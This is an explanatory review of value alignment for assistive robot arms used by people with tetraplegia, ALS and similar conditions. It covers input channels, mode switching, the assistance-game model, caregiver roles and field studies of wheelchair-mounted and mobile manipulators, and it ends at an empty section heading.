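# Value alignment for assistive robots serving people with severe motor disabilities

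## Who the users are, what the robots do, and what alignment means here

An assistive robot for a person with a severe motor disability does physical tasks that the person's arms and hands cannot do, such as lifting a cup, wiping a table or bringing a fork to the mouth. Severe motor disability means the loss of most arm and hand function, for example from a high spinal cord injury, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) or muscular dystrophy. Value alignment is the problem of getting a machine to act on what a person wants. This is a practical problem for these users because they can send the robot only a few signals, and the software has to infer the rest of what they want.

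*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-day study in the home of a 39-year-old man who had lived for 19 years with a complete spinal cord injury at the fifth cervical level (C5). He wore a fabric sleeve on each forearm, and the 128 electrodes in each sleeve picked up electrical activity from his muscles, including muscles he could not visibly move. Software sorted this activity into a handful of wrist gestures, which controlled a wheeled robot with one arm. On each of the last seven days, he practised getting a drink with the robot, which fetched a cup from a table and held the straw near his mouth.

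Taking a drink involves decisions that a person with working arms makes without noticing. Here, a person or the software had to identify which object on the table was the cup, and decide how fast the arm should move near the user's face, how close the straw should stop, and whether the user or the software should line up the gripper. In a related task, putting a lid on a cup, the vision software at first mistook the two-coloured cup for the lid, which helped make that trial 1.25 minutes slower than steering by hand signals alone.

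### The users

Most of the research concerns people with tetraplegia (also called quadriplegia), a partial or complete loss of movement and sensation in all four limbs and the trunk, usually after damage to the spinal cord in the neck. According to *Stakeholders and Contextual Factors in the Implementation of Assistive Robotic Arms* (Fosbrooke, Riguzzi and Raab, 2025), about 15.4 million people live with a spinal cord injury. Only some of them have tetraplegia. People with tetraplegia tend to rank regaining arm and hand function above walking.

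It is hard to tell from the diagnosis alone what a given person can do. Injuries higher in the neck generally take away more movement, so someone injured at C3 may be able to move only the head and face, while someone injured at C6 can often still lift the wrist. Yang and colleagues also tested a 74-year-old with a C6 injury, and their software could tell apart as many as ten of his gestures. The man with the C5 injury could manage five with his left hand and only three reliably with his right. The time since injury or diagnosis also matters. The four participants in *Clinical Evaluation of a Tongue-Controlled Wrist Abduction-Adduction Assistance* (2026), a trial of a powered arm brace, were a man diagnosed with ALS fifteen months earlier and three people who had injured their necks nine months, eighteen months and thirty-five years earlier. After thirty-five years, a person has probably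 long since decided how they like a cup held, while someone injured nine months ago may still be finding out.

ALS progressively destroys the nerve cells that drive the muscles, so an input channel (the device or body signal through which the user commands the robot) that works now may be useless months later. The muscular dystrophies are inherited diseases that weaken the muscles themselves, mostly over years. In the Duchenne form, the shoulders usually fail well before the fingers, so a person may be able to move a small joystick but not lift a glass. Cerebral palsy comes from an early brain injury and does not progress in that way, but it can cause involuntary movement and unclear speech, both of which make commands harder for a sensor to detect correctly.

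Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2025) chose eye movement as the input in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* because it often remains when other movement does not. They list fatigue, drooping eyelids and squint among the problems that interfere with eye tracking. In their survey, two respondents said their limitations varied from day to day, and three said their disability had lessened over time. After a night without sleep, the man in the home study seemed to miss several of the cues to make a gesture. A robot that learns its user's signals only once, at installation, will therefore misread them fairly soon.

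### The robots

A wheelchair-mounted arm is a robot arm fixed to a power wheelchair and controlled by the person sitting in it. Kinova's Jaco is a widely used commercial model. People use these arms for everyday tasks such as serving drinks, which more than 70 percent of those who had one did in *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, a survey of people with ALS. The arm moves with the chair but can reach only what the chair can get close to, so it can't help someone lying in bed in another room.

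Mobile manipulators carry their arm on their own wheeled base. The one in the drinking scene, Hello Robot's Stretch, can go to the kitchen while its user stays put. In *Independence in the Home* (2023), a man with quadriplegia named Henry used a mobile manipulator to take a towel from a shelf and wipe water off a table, and in another task to fetch a cup and set it on the armrest of his wheelchair. But the robot often works out of the user's sight, and the user then has to judge distances from camera images.

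Feeding robots have the narrowest job of these machines. They stand at the table or beside the user and move food from a plate to the mouth. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) presents a utensil that such robots can hold. Four users at a residential community for adults with physical disabilities tried an early version on a feeding robot named Obi. The categories overlap, because general-purpose robots can also feed people. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), a general household robot spooned yogurt to eight people with motor impairments and succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts.

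Research on assistive robots does not follow need very closely. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2024) reviews 87 papers. Many cover feeding, fetching and getting around, but few cover dressing, bathing or managing medicines, which many people need help with. Half of the papers involved no participant with a disability, even though researchers in the field want to build what users want.

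### More movements than signals

A degree of freedom is one independent direction in which an arm can move or turn, or one independent signal that a user can give. To put a cup anywhere in a room at any tilt, an arm needs six: three to set the position and three to set the orientation. Opening and closing the gripper adds a seventh. Each works in two directions, so there are fourteen separate commands. In *Wireless intraoral tongue control of an assistive robotic arm*, Andreasen Struijk, Egsgaard and colleagues (2017) used a sensor plate inside the mouth to let a person with tetraplegia issue all fourteen with the tongue. A mobile robot adds the movements of its base. The robot in *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) had 22 degrees of freedom in total.

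The user's input has far fewer degrees of freedom. An ordinary joystick gives two degrees of freedom, and many people with tetraplegia cannot use a joystick, as *Visual Sensor Fusion Based Autonomous Robotic System for Assistive Drinking* notes. Gaze also gives only two, because it selects a point on a flat image, while the arm moves in three dimensions. The usual solution is to split the robot's movements into modes, so that the same few signals control different movements in each. The man in the home study had one mode for the arm and driving, one for the arm and gripper, and one for the wrist, and he had to step through them to complete a task.

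Modes let the user make every movement, but slowly. Tasks in that study each took from about two minutes to more than twelve. The alternative is to let the software choose some of the movements. Alignment matters then because the software decides whatever the user does not specify.

### Which goal, which way, and who decides

Value alignment for assistive robots comes down to what the user wants done now, how they want it done, and who should decide the next movement. These are usually called the goal, the preference and control authority.

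Users commonly want to set the goal themselves. Nanavati and colleagues found that in robot-assisted feeding, users often want to pick the bite. The difficulty is mostly in communicating that choice, since a glance at a cup might mean "give me a drink", "refill that", "move it out of the way" or nothing.

*Improving through Interaction* (2026), on how robots learn preferences, points out that the goal of a physical task is often objective, while people differ in how they want to reach it. For *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), researchers asked people with paralysis about a robot that fetched things in a kitchen. They set out to learn three everyday preferences: how fast the robot moved, how often it announced what it was doing, and how far away it stopped.

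A robot can deliver the right drink in the right way and still take away control that the user wanted to keep, so control authority needs to be considered separately from other preferences. A designer who has worked out the user's goal and preferred way of reaching it will be tempted to let the software take over because it is faster, but users do not always want that. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024) had people do kitchen tasks with predefined autonomous actions and with a joystick, and then let them choose between the two as they went. Participants preferred full joystick control even though it took more mental work, and they described greater freedom and a sense of accomplishment.

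### Reward functions and the assistance game

To act on any of this, software needs the user's wishes in a form it can calculate with. The standard form is a reward function, a numerical score of outcomes or actions that represents what the user values. For the drink, a crude reward function might give ten points when the straw reaches the lips, subtract one point for every five seconds of waiting, and subtract more for speed near the face. People weight these terms differently, so an impatient user and a nervous one could share every term and still want the robot to behave quite differently.

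The robot does not know the weights. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this ignorance into a formal model, which many researchers now call an assistance game. Person and robot pursue the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The formal version is a two-player game

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

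where $S$ is the set of states of the world, $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. $\Theta$ holds the possible values of the hidden parameter $\theta$ (the weights, in the drink example), $P_0$ is the probability distribution over starting states and values of $\theta$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. At every step both players receive the same $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot does not.

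An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, also infers a reward function from behaviour, but it assumes that the person acts as well as possible, as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this is generally not the best way for a person to behave. In their example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Acting alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that starts with no idea of the values would conclude that the person likes paperclips a good deal and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. Making one of each is worth slightly less to the person, 1.00, but it lets the robot infer that the person is nearly indifferent, so the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

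People seem to teach robots what they want without being prompted. In the experiments for *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), participants picked ingredients for a recipe that the robot had to guess. They succeeded more often with a robot designed to expect teaching than with one that used plain inverse reinforcement learning. One participant described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes quickly.

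The model treats every input as evidence about what the person wants, which suits people with severe motor disabilities because they can give few inputs. It fits them poorly in other respects. A person who cannot move their arms cannot show a robot how to tilt a cup, so the set $A^H$ is small and much of the teaching has to pass through the same few gestures, glances or words that also steer the robot. The model also keeps $\theta$ fixed for the whole game, which is a poor fit for users who tire by evening or have a progressive disease. The model can account for control authority, since $R$ depends on who does what as well as on the state of the world, but a designer who scores only whether the drink arrived leaves control authority out of the reward.

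### Assistance as value alignment

Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, argues that all robotic assistance is a special kind of value alignment problem. Ordinary value alignment requires only that the robot's and the person's objectives match, which could in principle be achieved by persuading the person to adopt the robot's. Assistive value alignment also requires the robot to identify the person's preference and carry it out. Unlike a white cane, such a robot chooses its own actions, but it takes its goals from the user.

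The thesis describes any assistive system by its people, its space and its time, a scheme that Newman and colleagues drew from a review of more than 200 papers, *Helping People Through Space and Time*. Space means where the robot's action has its effect: on the surroundings (moving the cup), the user's body (repositioning an arm) or what the user knows (saying that the cup is empty). Time means what prompts the robot to act. A reactive robot waits for a command, a proactive one brings water because it is a hot afternoon, and a third kind acts at the same time as the user, for instance by straightening the gripper as the user drives it forward. Choices about time are largely choices about control authority. The scheme describes the options, but the user still has to say which is welcome. Newman's own experiments point to a need for continual personalisation, which suggests that the user's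 answer will change over time.

The assistance game models only one human, so it leaves out the other people around the robot. Newman divides the people around a robot into targets of assistance, whose goals the robot serves, and interactants, whom it must treat with ordinary care but whose goals it does not adopt. If a person with a spinal cord injury uses a robot arm to eat at a restaurant with friends, the friends are interactants. The robot should avoid hitting them, but it need not follow their opinions about what its user should eat.

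### The caregiver

A caregiver does not fit neatly into either role. Most of these users depend on one, and the robot is supposed to lighten the caregiver's work as well. User and caregiver often want the same thing, but often enough they do not, even over something as small as a bite of food. One woman interviewed for *WAFFLE* (2025), a paper on when a feeding robot should offer the next bite, said "It drives me crazy when I'm talking to somebody" and a human caregiver comes at her with the food. She also said caregivers watched the television more than they watched her. A robot that learned its timing from those caregivers would learn to offer food at the wrong moments.

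Developers can make the same mistake on a larger scale. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) argues that they often build assistive robots around the needs of caregivers and treat the user's autonomy as a problem to solve. Some proposals give the caregiver the final decision. One option in *Designing for Caregiving* (2022), which concerns homes for older people, is for the robot to check with the caregiver whenever a resident asks for something outside the prescribed care. That may suit a resident with dementia, but it would make little sense for a 39-year-old of sound mind who wants a second energy drink.

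Users do not want caregivers shut out. Participants in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) imagined caregivers working alongside a feeding robot and stepping in or redirecting it when necessary. *WeHelp* (2024) interviewed a 70-year-old wheelchair user and the daughter who cares for her, and concluded that the caregiver should be able to steer the robot by hand for jobs such as opening an unfamiliar door. The mother thought she would find help in the bathroom less embarrassing from a robot than from a stranger. The most defensible default seems to be that the robot serves the user's goals, even when a caregiver operates it on the user's behalf. This leaves hard cases unresolved, especially when the caregiver thinks the user is about to get hurt.

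Asking a caregiver what the user wants is not a reliable substitute for asking the user. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues surveyed users, relatives and medical professionals with separate sets of questions because these groups' views can differ.

### When the user cannot push the robot away

All robots make mistakes, and most people who work near one can respond by leaning back, shoving the arm aside, or putting the robot down and picking up the cup themselves. These responses are rarely listed as safety features, but a person with a severe motor disability often can't do any of them. The robot also does its most delicate work at the person's face, where, as Nanavati and colleagues point out, a feeding failure can cause choking or cuts.

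The same loss makes the robot slower to learn. Some preference-learning methods treat a push against the robot's arm as a correction, a sign that it should have taken a different path. If the user cannot push, the software gets no such evidence and could easily wrongly treat stillness as approval.

The stop command remains, and the review by Nanavati and colleagues found that users want full power to stop their robot at any time. But a stop command depends on an input channel with the same weak signals and errors as any other command. The only failure in the 100 feeding attempts of 2019 happened when a participant clicked the stop button by accident. That error lost a spoonful of yogurt, but a stop command that the robot misses could do much more harm. In the home study, software slowed the robot's base near obstacles, but nothing comparable was in place to detect contact by the arm or wrist.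 The user watched those through the cameras, and a researcher stayed close enough to stop the robot.

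## What daily use of wheelchair-mounted arms has shown

The wheelchair-mounted arms on sale today have no software for working out what their users want. The user commands every movement, usually through the joystick, head control or breath-operated switch that already steers the wheelchair, so the arm can't act on a wrong guess about the user's goal. The Jaco does offer a few extras, such as a "drinking mode", but the user has to select them and they don't involve guessing either. Software that infers goals or preferences has to do better than these arms, which makes them a good baseline.

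Klebbe, Scherzinger and Eicher (2022), in *Assistive Robots for Patients With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, describe a trade-off in direct control. It keeps the user in charge and is fairly safe close to the body, even in cluttered and changing surroundings, but it requires a lot of concentration and physical effort from people with little strength.

### From the Manus to the Jaco

Assistive Innovations calls its first product, the Manus, the world's first assistive robot arm. Its current model is the iARM. Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken (2023) recount in *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* that people who tried the Manus found it "too slow" and said it needed "too many commands". The Canadian company Kinova released the Jaco in 2008 to overcome the bulk and unintuitive controls of earlier arms, according to *Benefits Of Jaco Robotic Arm On Independent Living And Social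 Participation*.

Users had the same complaint about the newer arm. Kronhardt and colleagues also cite interviews with three people who used a Jaco every day. All three had stopped eating with it because they had to switch modes so often, and had gone back to being fed by caregivers.

The Jaco and the iARM each cost more than $40,000, according to the developers of a cheaper rival, on a page published by NIBIB, a US government research institute. Who pays depends on where the user lives. In the Netherlands, Zorginstituut Nederland's official ruling *Robotarm in de thuissituatie of AWBZ-instelling* (2008) made basic health insurance cover an arm used at home, including the cost of moving it to a new wheelchair. German insurers decide case by case after the patient tries the arm, and the supplier usually films the trial for them.

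American insurers mostly refuse to cover wheelchair-mounted arms. Molina Healthcare's *Wheelchair-Mounted Robotic Arm Devices* (2024) classes them as experimental, and Anthem's *Robotic Arm Assistive Devices* (2026) calls them "investigational and not medically necessary" on the grounds that the studies are small and mostly took place outside everyday settings. Medi-Cal, California's public insurance programme, is an exception. It added robot arms to its equipment manual in 2024, as Disability Rights California's *How To Get Medi-Cal To Cover An Assistive Robotic Arm* explains.

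### What people with ALS expected and what they did

*User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm* followed patients at nine German ALS centres, which had started the process of getting a Jaco arm for 158 people. Of these, 85 answered questions about what they expected to do with it. Thirty-two of the 85 received one, and 14 answered again after at least three months of use. Ten of the 14 used the arm daily, and the other four used it several times a week.

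| Use | Expected (85 people) | Actual (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 89% | 79% |
| Serving drinks | 86% | 79% |
| Movements close to the body, such as scratching or putting on glasses | 88% | 71% |
| Pressing buttons | 87% | 71% |
| Opening doors | 85% | 64% |

With 14 people, each person accounts for seven percentage points, so the drop from one column to the other is only weak evidence of mild disappointment. The order is more informative. People used the arm for small things that come up many times a day. Some also used it to take medicine or reposition a paralysed arm. Nobody used it to prepare a meal, probably because cooking tends to need two hands and the Jaco provides one.

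All 14 respondents found the arm useful, felt safe with it and were satisfied with its reliability. Scores from 4 to 6 on the 0-to-10 scale counted as "safe", so some of their ratings could have been lukewarm. Nine would strongly recommend the arm, four were undecided and one would not recommend it.

These 14 people had come through a long selection process. The clinics prescribed an arm only to patients who could operate one. Fifty-three people answered the first survey but never received an arm. Sixteen of them turned out to be unsuited to it, some because their disease had progressed, and insurers turned down 15 others. Eleven declined the arm, and 11 died before it arrived. Those who received one waited 230 days on average, and one waited 645.

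Of the 32 recipients, 18 were lost to follow-up before the second survey. The true share of daily users could be anywhere from 31 percent, if none of those 18 used the arm daily, to 88 percent, if all of them did. The study shows that some people with ALS use an arm every day and like it, but not how common that is. Better figures may come from trials in people's homes, such as the one planned in *Assistive Robotic Arm to Support Activities of Daily Living* (Fosbrooke, Christen and colleagues, 2026).

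### Drinking at one's own pace, and being left alone

Two studies from Quebec looked at people who had lived with a Jaco for longer. Beaudoin, Lettre and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term use of the JACO robotic arm*, studied seven users and five family caregivers. They had to drop six of the nine tasks in a standard test of arm function, most of which needed two hands or took too long with the Jaco. The remaining three were moving a jar, handling coins and picking up small objects. Four of the seven users could do none of these without the robot. Most users were satisfied, while the effect on their caregivers was slight.

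*Social impact of the JACO wheelchair-mounted robotic arm on users* (Atigossou, Faieta and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain how both can be true. It reports interviews with 21 users, who had had a Jaco for 4.1 years on average, and 11 caregivers, all of them parents. One user said that a coffee took an hour when someone else held the cup. With the Jaco it took less time, and the user added, "I can drink at my own pace." A drinking robot that learned only to be quick would not take into account the user's control over the pace.

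Time apart mattered at least as much. One parent could now drop their child at the cinema and drive home, as other parents do. Others worried less about going out because the user could reach the phone, open a door or pick up something from the floor. One user said the arm had kept a partner from becoming an attendant. Another parent said that "the small 15% is worth 100%", though their child still needed help with 80 to 85 percent of things.

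Most of the parents reported little or no change in the burden of care, and attendants still came to dress and bathe the users. One parent could not leave at all because the user's ventilator might fail. *The use of robotic arms for individuals with severe upper-limb disabilities* (Fortin-Bédard, Atigossou and colleagues, 2025) cites much more optimistic earlier estimates of 1.2 hours of help saved a day with the Manus and a possible 41 percent cut in caregiving time with the Jaco. But the Jaco figure came from a model based on the estimates of people who had only just tried the arm. The parents' reports are few, but they deserve more weight because they come from living with the arm.

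For alignment, this means hours of care saved are a poor proxy for what users value. An insurer that looks for better health outcomes will also tend to overlook the value of an afternoon at the cinema, even if it is right that the evidence is thin. A reward function that counts completed tasks has the same problem, since a caregiver could complete nearly all of them faster.

How often someone uses the arm is also an unreliable guide to what they want from it. One user asked other people to open doors, mostly out of habit. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, some participants said they would try the arm first when alone but might turn to a caregiver when time was short. Software that recorded such a person accepting a drink from a caregiver at lunch could wrongly infer that they would not want the robot to bring them one later,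 when they were alone.

The arm also caused problems. It got in the way when someone lifted the user out of the chair or pulled a sweater over their head, and one parent sometimes hit it while feeding the user. After a worn-out motor failed, another parent began asking someone nearby to be available before going out. Money was also a worry. One caregiver had raised $3,500 in two years towards an arm that then cost roughly ten times as much, and another, whose child's arm was seven years old, was tired at the thought of starting again.

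Both Quebec studies recruited users through Kinova, and Atigossou and colleagues could not reach eight of the 31 people they had hoped to interview, so people who had stopped using their robotic arm are probably under-represented.

### The limits of an arm on a wheelchair

Some of the slowness that users complain about comes from the arms' limited speed rather than the controls. According to Kinova (2024), the Jaco moves at no more than 20 centimetres a second, so it needs at least four and a half seconds to cover its full reach of 90 centimetres. The arms also have limited strength. The Jaco can hold 1.6 kilograms at mid-range but only 1.3 at full stretch, and the iARM can lift 1.5. A full 1.5-litre bottle of water weighs slightly more than 1.5 kilograms, which is too heavy for the iARM and for the Jaco at full stretch.

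A stronger arm would be heavier and would use more of the battery that drives the chair. The Jaco draws 25 watts on average while working. A Kinova manager told IEEE Spectrum that the company's research arms move faster partly because they don't have to run off a wheelchair battery. Wheelchair-mounted arms are also kept slow for safety. *JACO Assistive Robotic Device* explains that a light arm with limited power can't hit anyone hard enough to hurt them, which matters a good deal to a user who can't push it away. Better software could save the user some commands, but designers should not use it to recover all of the lost speed.

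The arm also adds bulk to a chair that has to fit through doorways. In *Beyond Cybathlon*, Scheidemann, Cramariuc and colleagues (2026) instead mounted an arm that can carry six kilograms on ANYmal, a four-legged walking robot with its own battery. Their one operator, Samuel Kunz, steered his wheelchair with his wrist as usual. He controlled the robot by moving a small joystick with his lips and by blowing or sucking to change modes and work the gripper. He trained for about 40 hours.

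The team entered the 2024 Cybathlon, a competition for assistive technology, in a race of ten everyday tasks with a ten-minute limit. Kunz used two robots, so that one could walk ahead to the next task while he worked with the other. In the final he completed eight tasks in 8 minutes 12 seconds and came third. The two teams ahead of him, both with wheelchair-mounted arms, completed nine each. He skipped the door task because getting himself and both robots through had taken about two minutes in practice.

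The team then tested a single robot in Kunz's home. For five of the seven tasks, he could tell it by voice where to go, and it walked there by itself before he took over to grasp or press something. He succeeded in 19 of 21 attempts. In one of the two failures, a speech recognition error sent the robot to the wrong object. This kind of mistake cannot happen with a directly controlled arm. Turning off a lamp took 75 seconds on average, and warming a meal took a little over four minutes.

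Kunz chose the other two tasks as things he would most enjoy having help with. One was pouring a glass of water and putting a straw in it, and the other was plugging in his wheelchair to charge, which took 35 seconds. He said he had no preference between a person's help and the robot's for the tasks he controlled entirely by hand, and slightly preferred the robot for those where it walked by itself. Kunz is a single, highly practised user, and the team had refined the controls with him over months, so the result shows what is possible but is weak evidence of how a new user would fare.

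### What direct control cannot give

Nearly everyone in these studies could already operate the arm. In the German study, people had to be able to operate the arm to get one. The trial behind the 41 percent estimate accepted only people who drove their wheelchair with a standard joystick and could press the buttons on the Jaco arm's joystick. The evidence for direct control therefore comes largely from people whose control signals were good enough for it.

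To move a cup, a person with only one reliable switch would have to step through the 16 movements that Kinova lists for the Jaco, selecting one at a time, and stay focused while the cup hung in the air. The arm gets no easier to control as a disease such as ALS weakens its user. A single-switch user still has full control authority over the arm, but can't send enough commands to get a drink with it.

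## How a few input signals control a robot arm

Users can control between one and three of an arm's seven movements at once, depending on their input device. A twisting joystick lets them control three, while a single switch lets them control one after a wait. They can switch modes to control the other movements, or software can turn each signal into a complete arm movement that suits the situation.

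### The input channels

The usual input is the hand joystick that already steers the wheelchair. Its two dimensions are continuous, so pushing it further makes the arm move faster. Kinova's own joystick adds a third dimension, which the user controls by twisting it. Tremor and weakness make people overshoot, or push diagonally when they meant to push straight. People with Duchenne muscular dystrophy can often keep using a small joystick for years, but people with ALS may lose the use of their hands early.

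A chin joystick works in the same way for someone who can move their head but not their hands. In *Control of a Wheelchair-Mounted 6DOF Assistive Robot With Chin and Finger Joysticks*, Rulik, Sunny and colleagues (2022) had ten healthy men use both kinds of stick to pick up objects from the ground, a table and a shelf. Every attempt succeeded, and the median times with the chin stick were all under a minute, 3 to 7.5 seconds longer than with the finger stick. The men had strong, steady necks, which many users do not. The researchers expect people with spinal injuries as high as C4 to be able to operate the system. Those with a C4 injury would almost certainly need the chin stick, since they usually cannot move their hands.

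A motion sensor worn on the head measures how far the user nods, turns or tilts their head, which gives up to three continuous input signals. Spasms and looking around the room can register as commands. Neck movement often survives a spinal cord injury that paralyses the hands, but ALS can weaken the neck too.

Sip-and-puff devices measure air pressure in a tube held between the lips. Hard and soft sips and puffs typically give up to four commands, with no fine control over direction. The device can mistake a soft puff for a hard one, and the user needs a good lip seal and steady breath, which people with ALS or muscular dystrophy tend to lose.

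A single switch requires one reliable movement, such as a twitch of the thumb or cheek, so people who have lost nearly all other movement can often still use one. The software highlights the options in turn, a method called scanning, and the user presses the switch when the right one comes up. If it highlighted each of the Jaco's 16 movements for one second, the user would wait about eight seconds on average, and a press that came a second late would select the wrong movement. Fatigue delays users' presses, and spasms cause accidental ones.

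An eye tracker uses a camera to estimate where the user is looking, which gives a two-dimensional signal. Gaze control suits many people with late-stage ALS, but they also need their eyes to see. If every glance selected an object, the user could not look around without setting off the arm, which researchers call the Midas touch problem. The usual remedy is to select an object only after the user has looked at it for a set time, called the dwell time. Even then, the tracker may pick the wrong one when two objects are close together. Gaze can also be a poor guide to attention. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues cite a person who was looking at an interviewer while focusing on a bottle behind the interviewer.

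Two Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person operates part of a robot that participants take to be automatic, investigated gaze control. The user looks at an object, and the robot does much of the reaching and grasping. One study was an online survey that asked users, relatives and medical professionals about everyday usability and preferred tasks. In the other, people without motor impairments used the physical robot, to help determine workable dwell times and how accurate the tracker needed to be. Those technical limits therefore come from people who are less likely to have drooping eyelids or tire quickly. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues note that most studies of eye-tracking control also recruit non-disabled people, even though disabled and non-disabled people experience input methods differently.

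With speech, a user can name any object or room, which gives far more choices than a switch. Speech works poorly for continuous control because the gripper may have gone too far by the time someone has said "stop". Background conversation and recognition errors cause wrong commands. Many people with spinal cord injuries can speak clearly, but ALS often slurs speech and eventually removes it.

Muscle sensors, like the forearm sleeves that Yang and colleagues used, detect a small set of gestures. Their readings change when the electrodes shift or their contact with the skin changes. The method needs some working nerve supply to the muscle, so the signal fades as ALS progresses.

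Brain implants record directly from the brain and do not need working muscles, so they could suit people with almost no movement left. In research trials, people have used them to control seven or more dimensions of a robot arm's movement at once. The implants require surgery, and their signals drift, so the software needs recalibrating. AI can help with noisy signals by inferring the user's goal, as the next section explains.

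Someone with ALS may switch from a hand joystick to a head sensor to an eye tracker within a few years. Each change can undo much of what the software has learned about that person's signals.

### Switching modes

When a two-axis joystick controls an arm with seven joints, the user normally steers the hand rather than the individual joints, and the software calculates joint angles that put the hand in the right place. Six joints are enough for that. The seventh lets the elbow take different positions, and the software usually chooses one. The user needs four modes to control the six hand movements and the gripper with two axes. Rulik and colleagues divide these controls into forward–back with left–right, up–down with turning, the two remaining tilts, and the gripper.

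Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning latent actions to control assistive robots*, describe what it takes to cut off a piece of tofu and pick it up with a fork:

1. Move the fork horizontally until it is above the tofu.
2. Switch to the tilt mode and angle the fork for cutting.
3. Switch to the up–down mode and press the fork into the tofu.
4. Switch back to the tilt mode and return the fork to upright.
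5. Switch to the up–down mode again and stab the piece.

That is four mode changes if the user makes no mistakes. If a button only steps forward through the four modes in order, making those changes takes nine presses.

Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, measured how much time people spend changing modes. Six able-bodied people used a Kinova arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar. They spent 17.4 percent of the task time changing modes, counting the time when the stick was still before and after each change. They averaged more than 100 changes each over about half an hour and did not get noticeably quicker at them.

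These people had working hands and a three-axis stick, which needs only three modes. The share could well be higher for someone with weak hands and a two-axis stick. The figure also leaves out tasks that people give up on. In interviews for the same study, the three daily Jaco users who had stopped using their robot arms to eat said it took a lot of concentration to remember which mode the arm was in. Kinova employees said forgetting the mode could be "a real nightmare".

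People will take a longer route to avoid changing modes. Herlant and colleagues had 15 people steer a dot past obstacles on a screen, with one mode for vertical movement and one for horizontal. Nearly everyone who faced a diagonal tunnel went through it when changing modes took no time, but some took a longer route with fewer changes when the researchers added a delay. The participants' choices mostly matched the fastest route, so software could predict when they would want to switch modes and switch for them. Able-bodied users were comfortable with automatic switching. But the calculation grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, and a real arm has many more dimensions than the dot.

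Newer methods try to reduce the number of mode switches on real arms. *Point and Go* (2025) changes the frame of reference for the user's commands to better fit the direction of the task. Average task time fell from 111.9 seconds with ordinary modes to 76.8, and mode changes fell from 11.1 to 7.4. *LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to choose the mode from the context of the task, and improves by using examples of the user's own switches. Its ten participants needed fewer manual changes and preferred it to the alternatives. However, an automatic change at the wrong moment could be worse than a slow manual one, because the same push of the stick would then produce a movement the user did not expect.

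### Head and muscle signals at home

Henry, the participant in *Independence in the Home*, cannot speak or use his hands after a brainstem stroke, but he can move his head and click a mouse button with his left thumb. For seven days in August 2023, he controlled a mobile robot in his home with a motion sensor on a chin strap. He suggested the strap, partly because it would stay in place during spasms.

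The user controlled one movement of the robot by nodding and another by turning his head. The robot stayed still until he had moved his head 10 degrees from its starting position, and then went faster the further he moved it, up to 35 degrees. The researchers left out sideways tilting because he could tilt his head only 17 degrees. He changed modes with patterns of clicks.

Every day he moved a blanket below his knees, picked up a tissue, wiped his face and threw the tissue away. This took about sixteen and a half minutes on the first day and just under nine on the last. He completed 13 of 17 set tasks without a researcher having to reset anything. A shared control feature, in which user input and software together determine the robot's movement, helped line up the gripper. It cut the time to fetch a can from about three metres away by 70 percent, but saved only one second when he cleared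 up two cups.

The sensor sometimes drifted, especially when his legs shook, and Henry could not tell until the robot moved by itself. Steering with his head also made it hard to look around. A screen with camera views helped, but he did not want it in front of him for tasks at his face. When the researchers asked which tasks he would give the robot instead of a caregiver, he put relieving an itch first and said he would gladly keep the robot beside him all day for that.

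Controlling the arm with muscle signals leaves the head free. For their twelve-day home study, Yang and colleagues had the man with the C5 injury try 23 gestures, and kept only rest and four wrist movements. At first he used all five gestures on both hands, and the software identified them correctly about 91 percent of the time for the left hand but only 77 percent for the right. Reducing the right hand to three gestures raised its accuracy to 98 percent but left him with two fewer commands.

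At 91 percent accuracy, the software misread the signal roughly twice a second, because it classified the signal about 25 times a second. To keep these errors from moving the robot, it discarded low-confidence readings and acted only when at least six of the last eleven agreed. This added a delay of about a quarter to just under half a second. In tests with cued gestures, averaging and voting over successive readings cut the false positive rate from 4.2 to 0.1 percent on the left hand and from 8.3 to 0.5 percent on the right.

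Training the system's software took about 30 minutes a day, including rests, and the researchers typically had to retrain it twice a day, mostly because a sleeve had shifted. The user could change modes by bending both wrists back or by saying "Hey Robot, Next Mode". He needed his voice to turn gesture control on and off, which Henry could not have done.

The daily drinking task got faster by about 33 seconds a day with gestures alone and by about 55 seconds a day when software helped align the gripper. Fetching an energy drink from the kitchen took 738 seconds in the one attempt with gestures alone and an average of 517 seconds in two attempts when software helped drive and align the robot, though practice may explain some of the difference. When the man made a steering error, the robot touched his torso but did not injure him. Each home study had only one user, so the results show that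 head and muscle control can work outside a laboratory, but not how many people could use it.

### Latent actions

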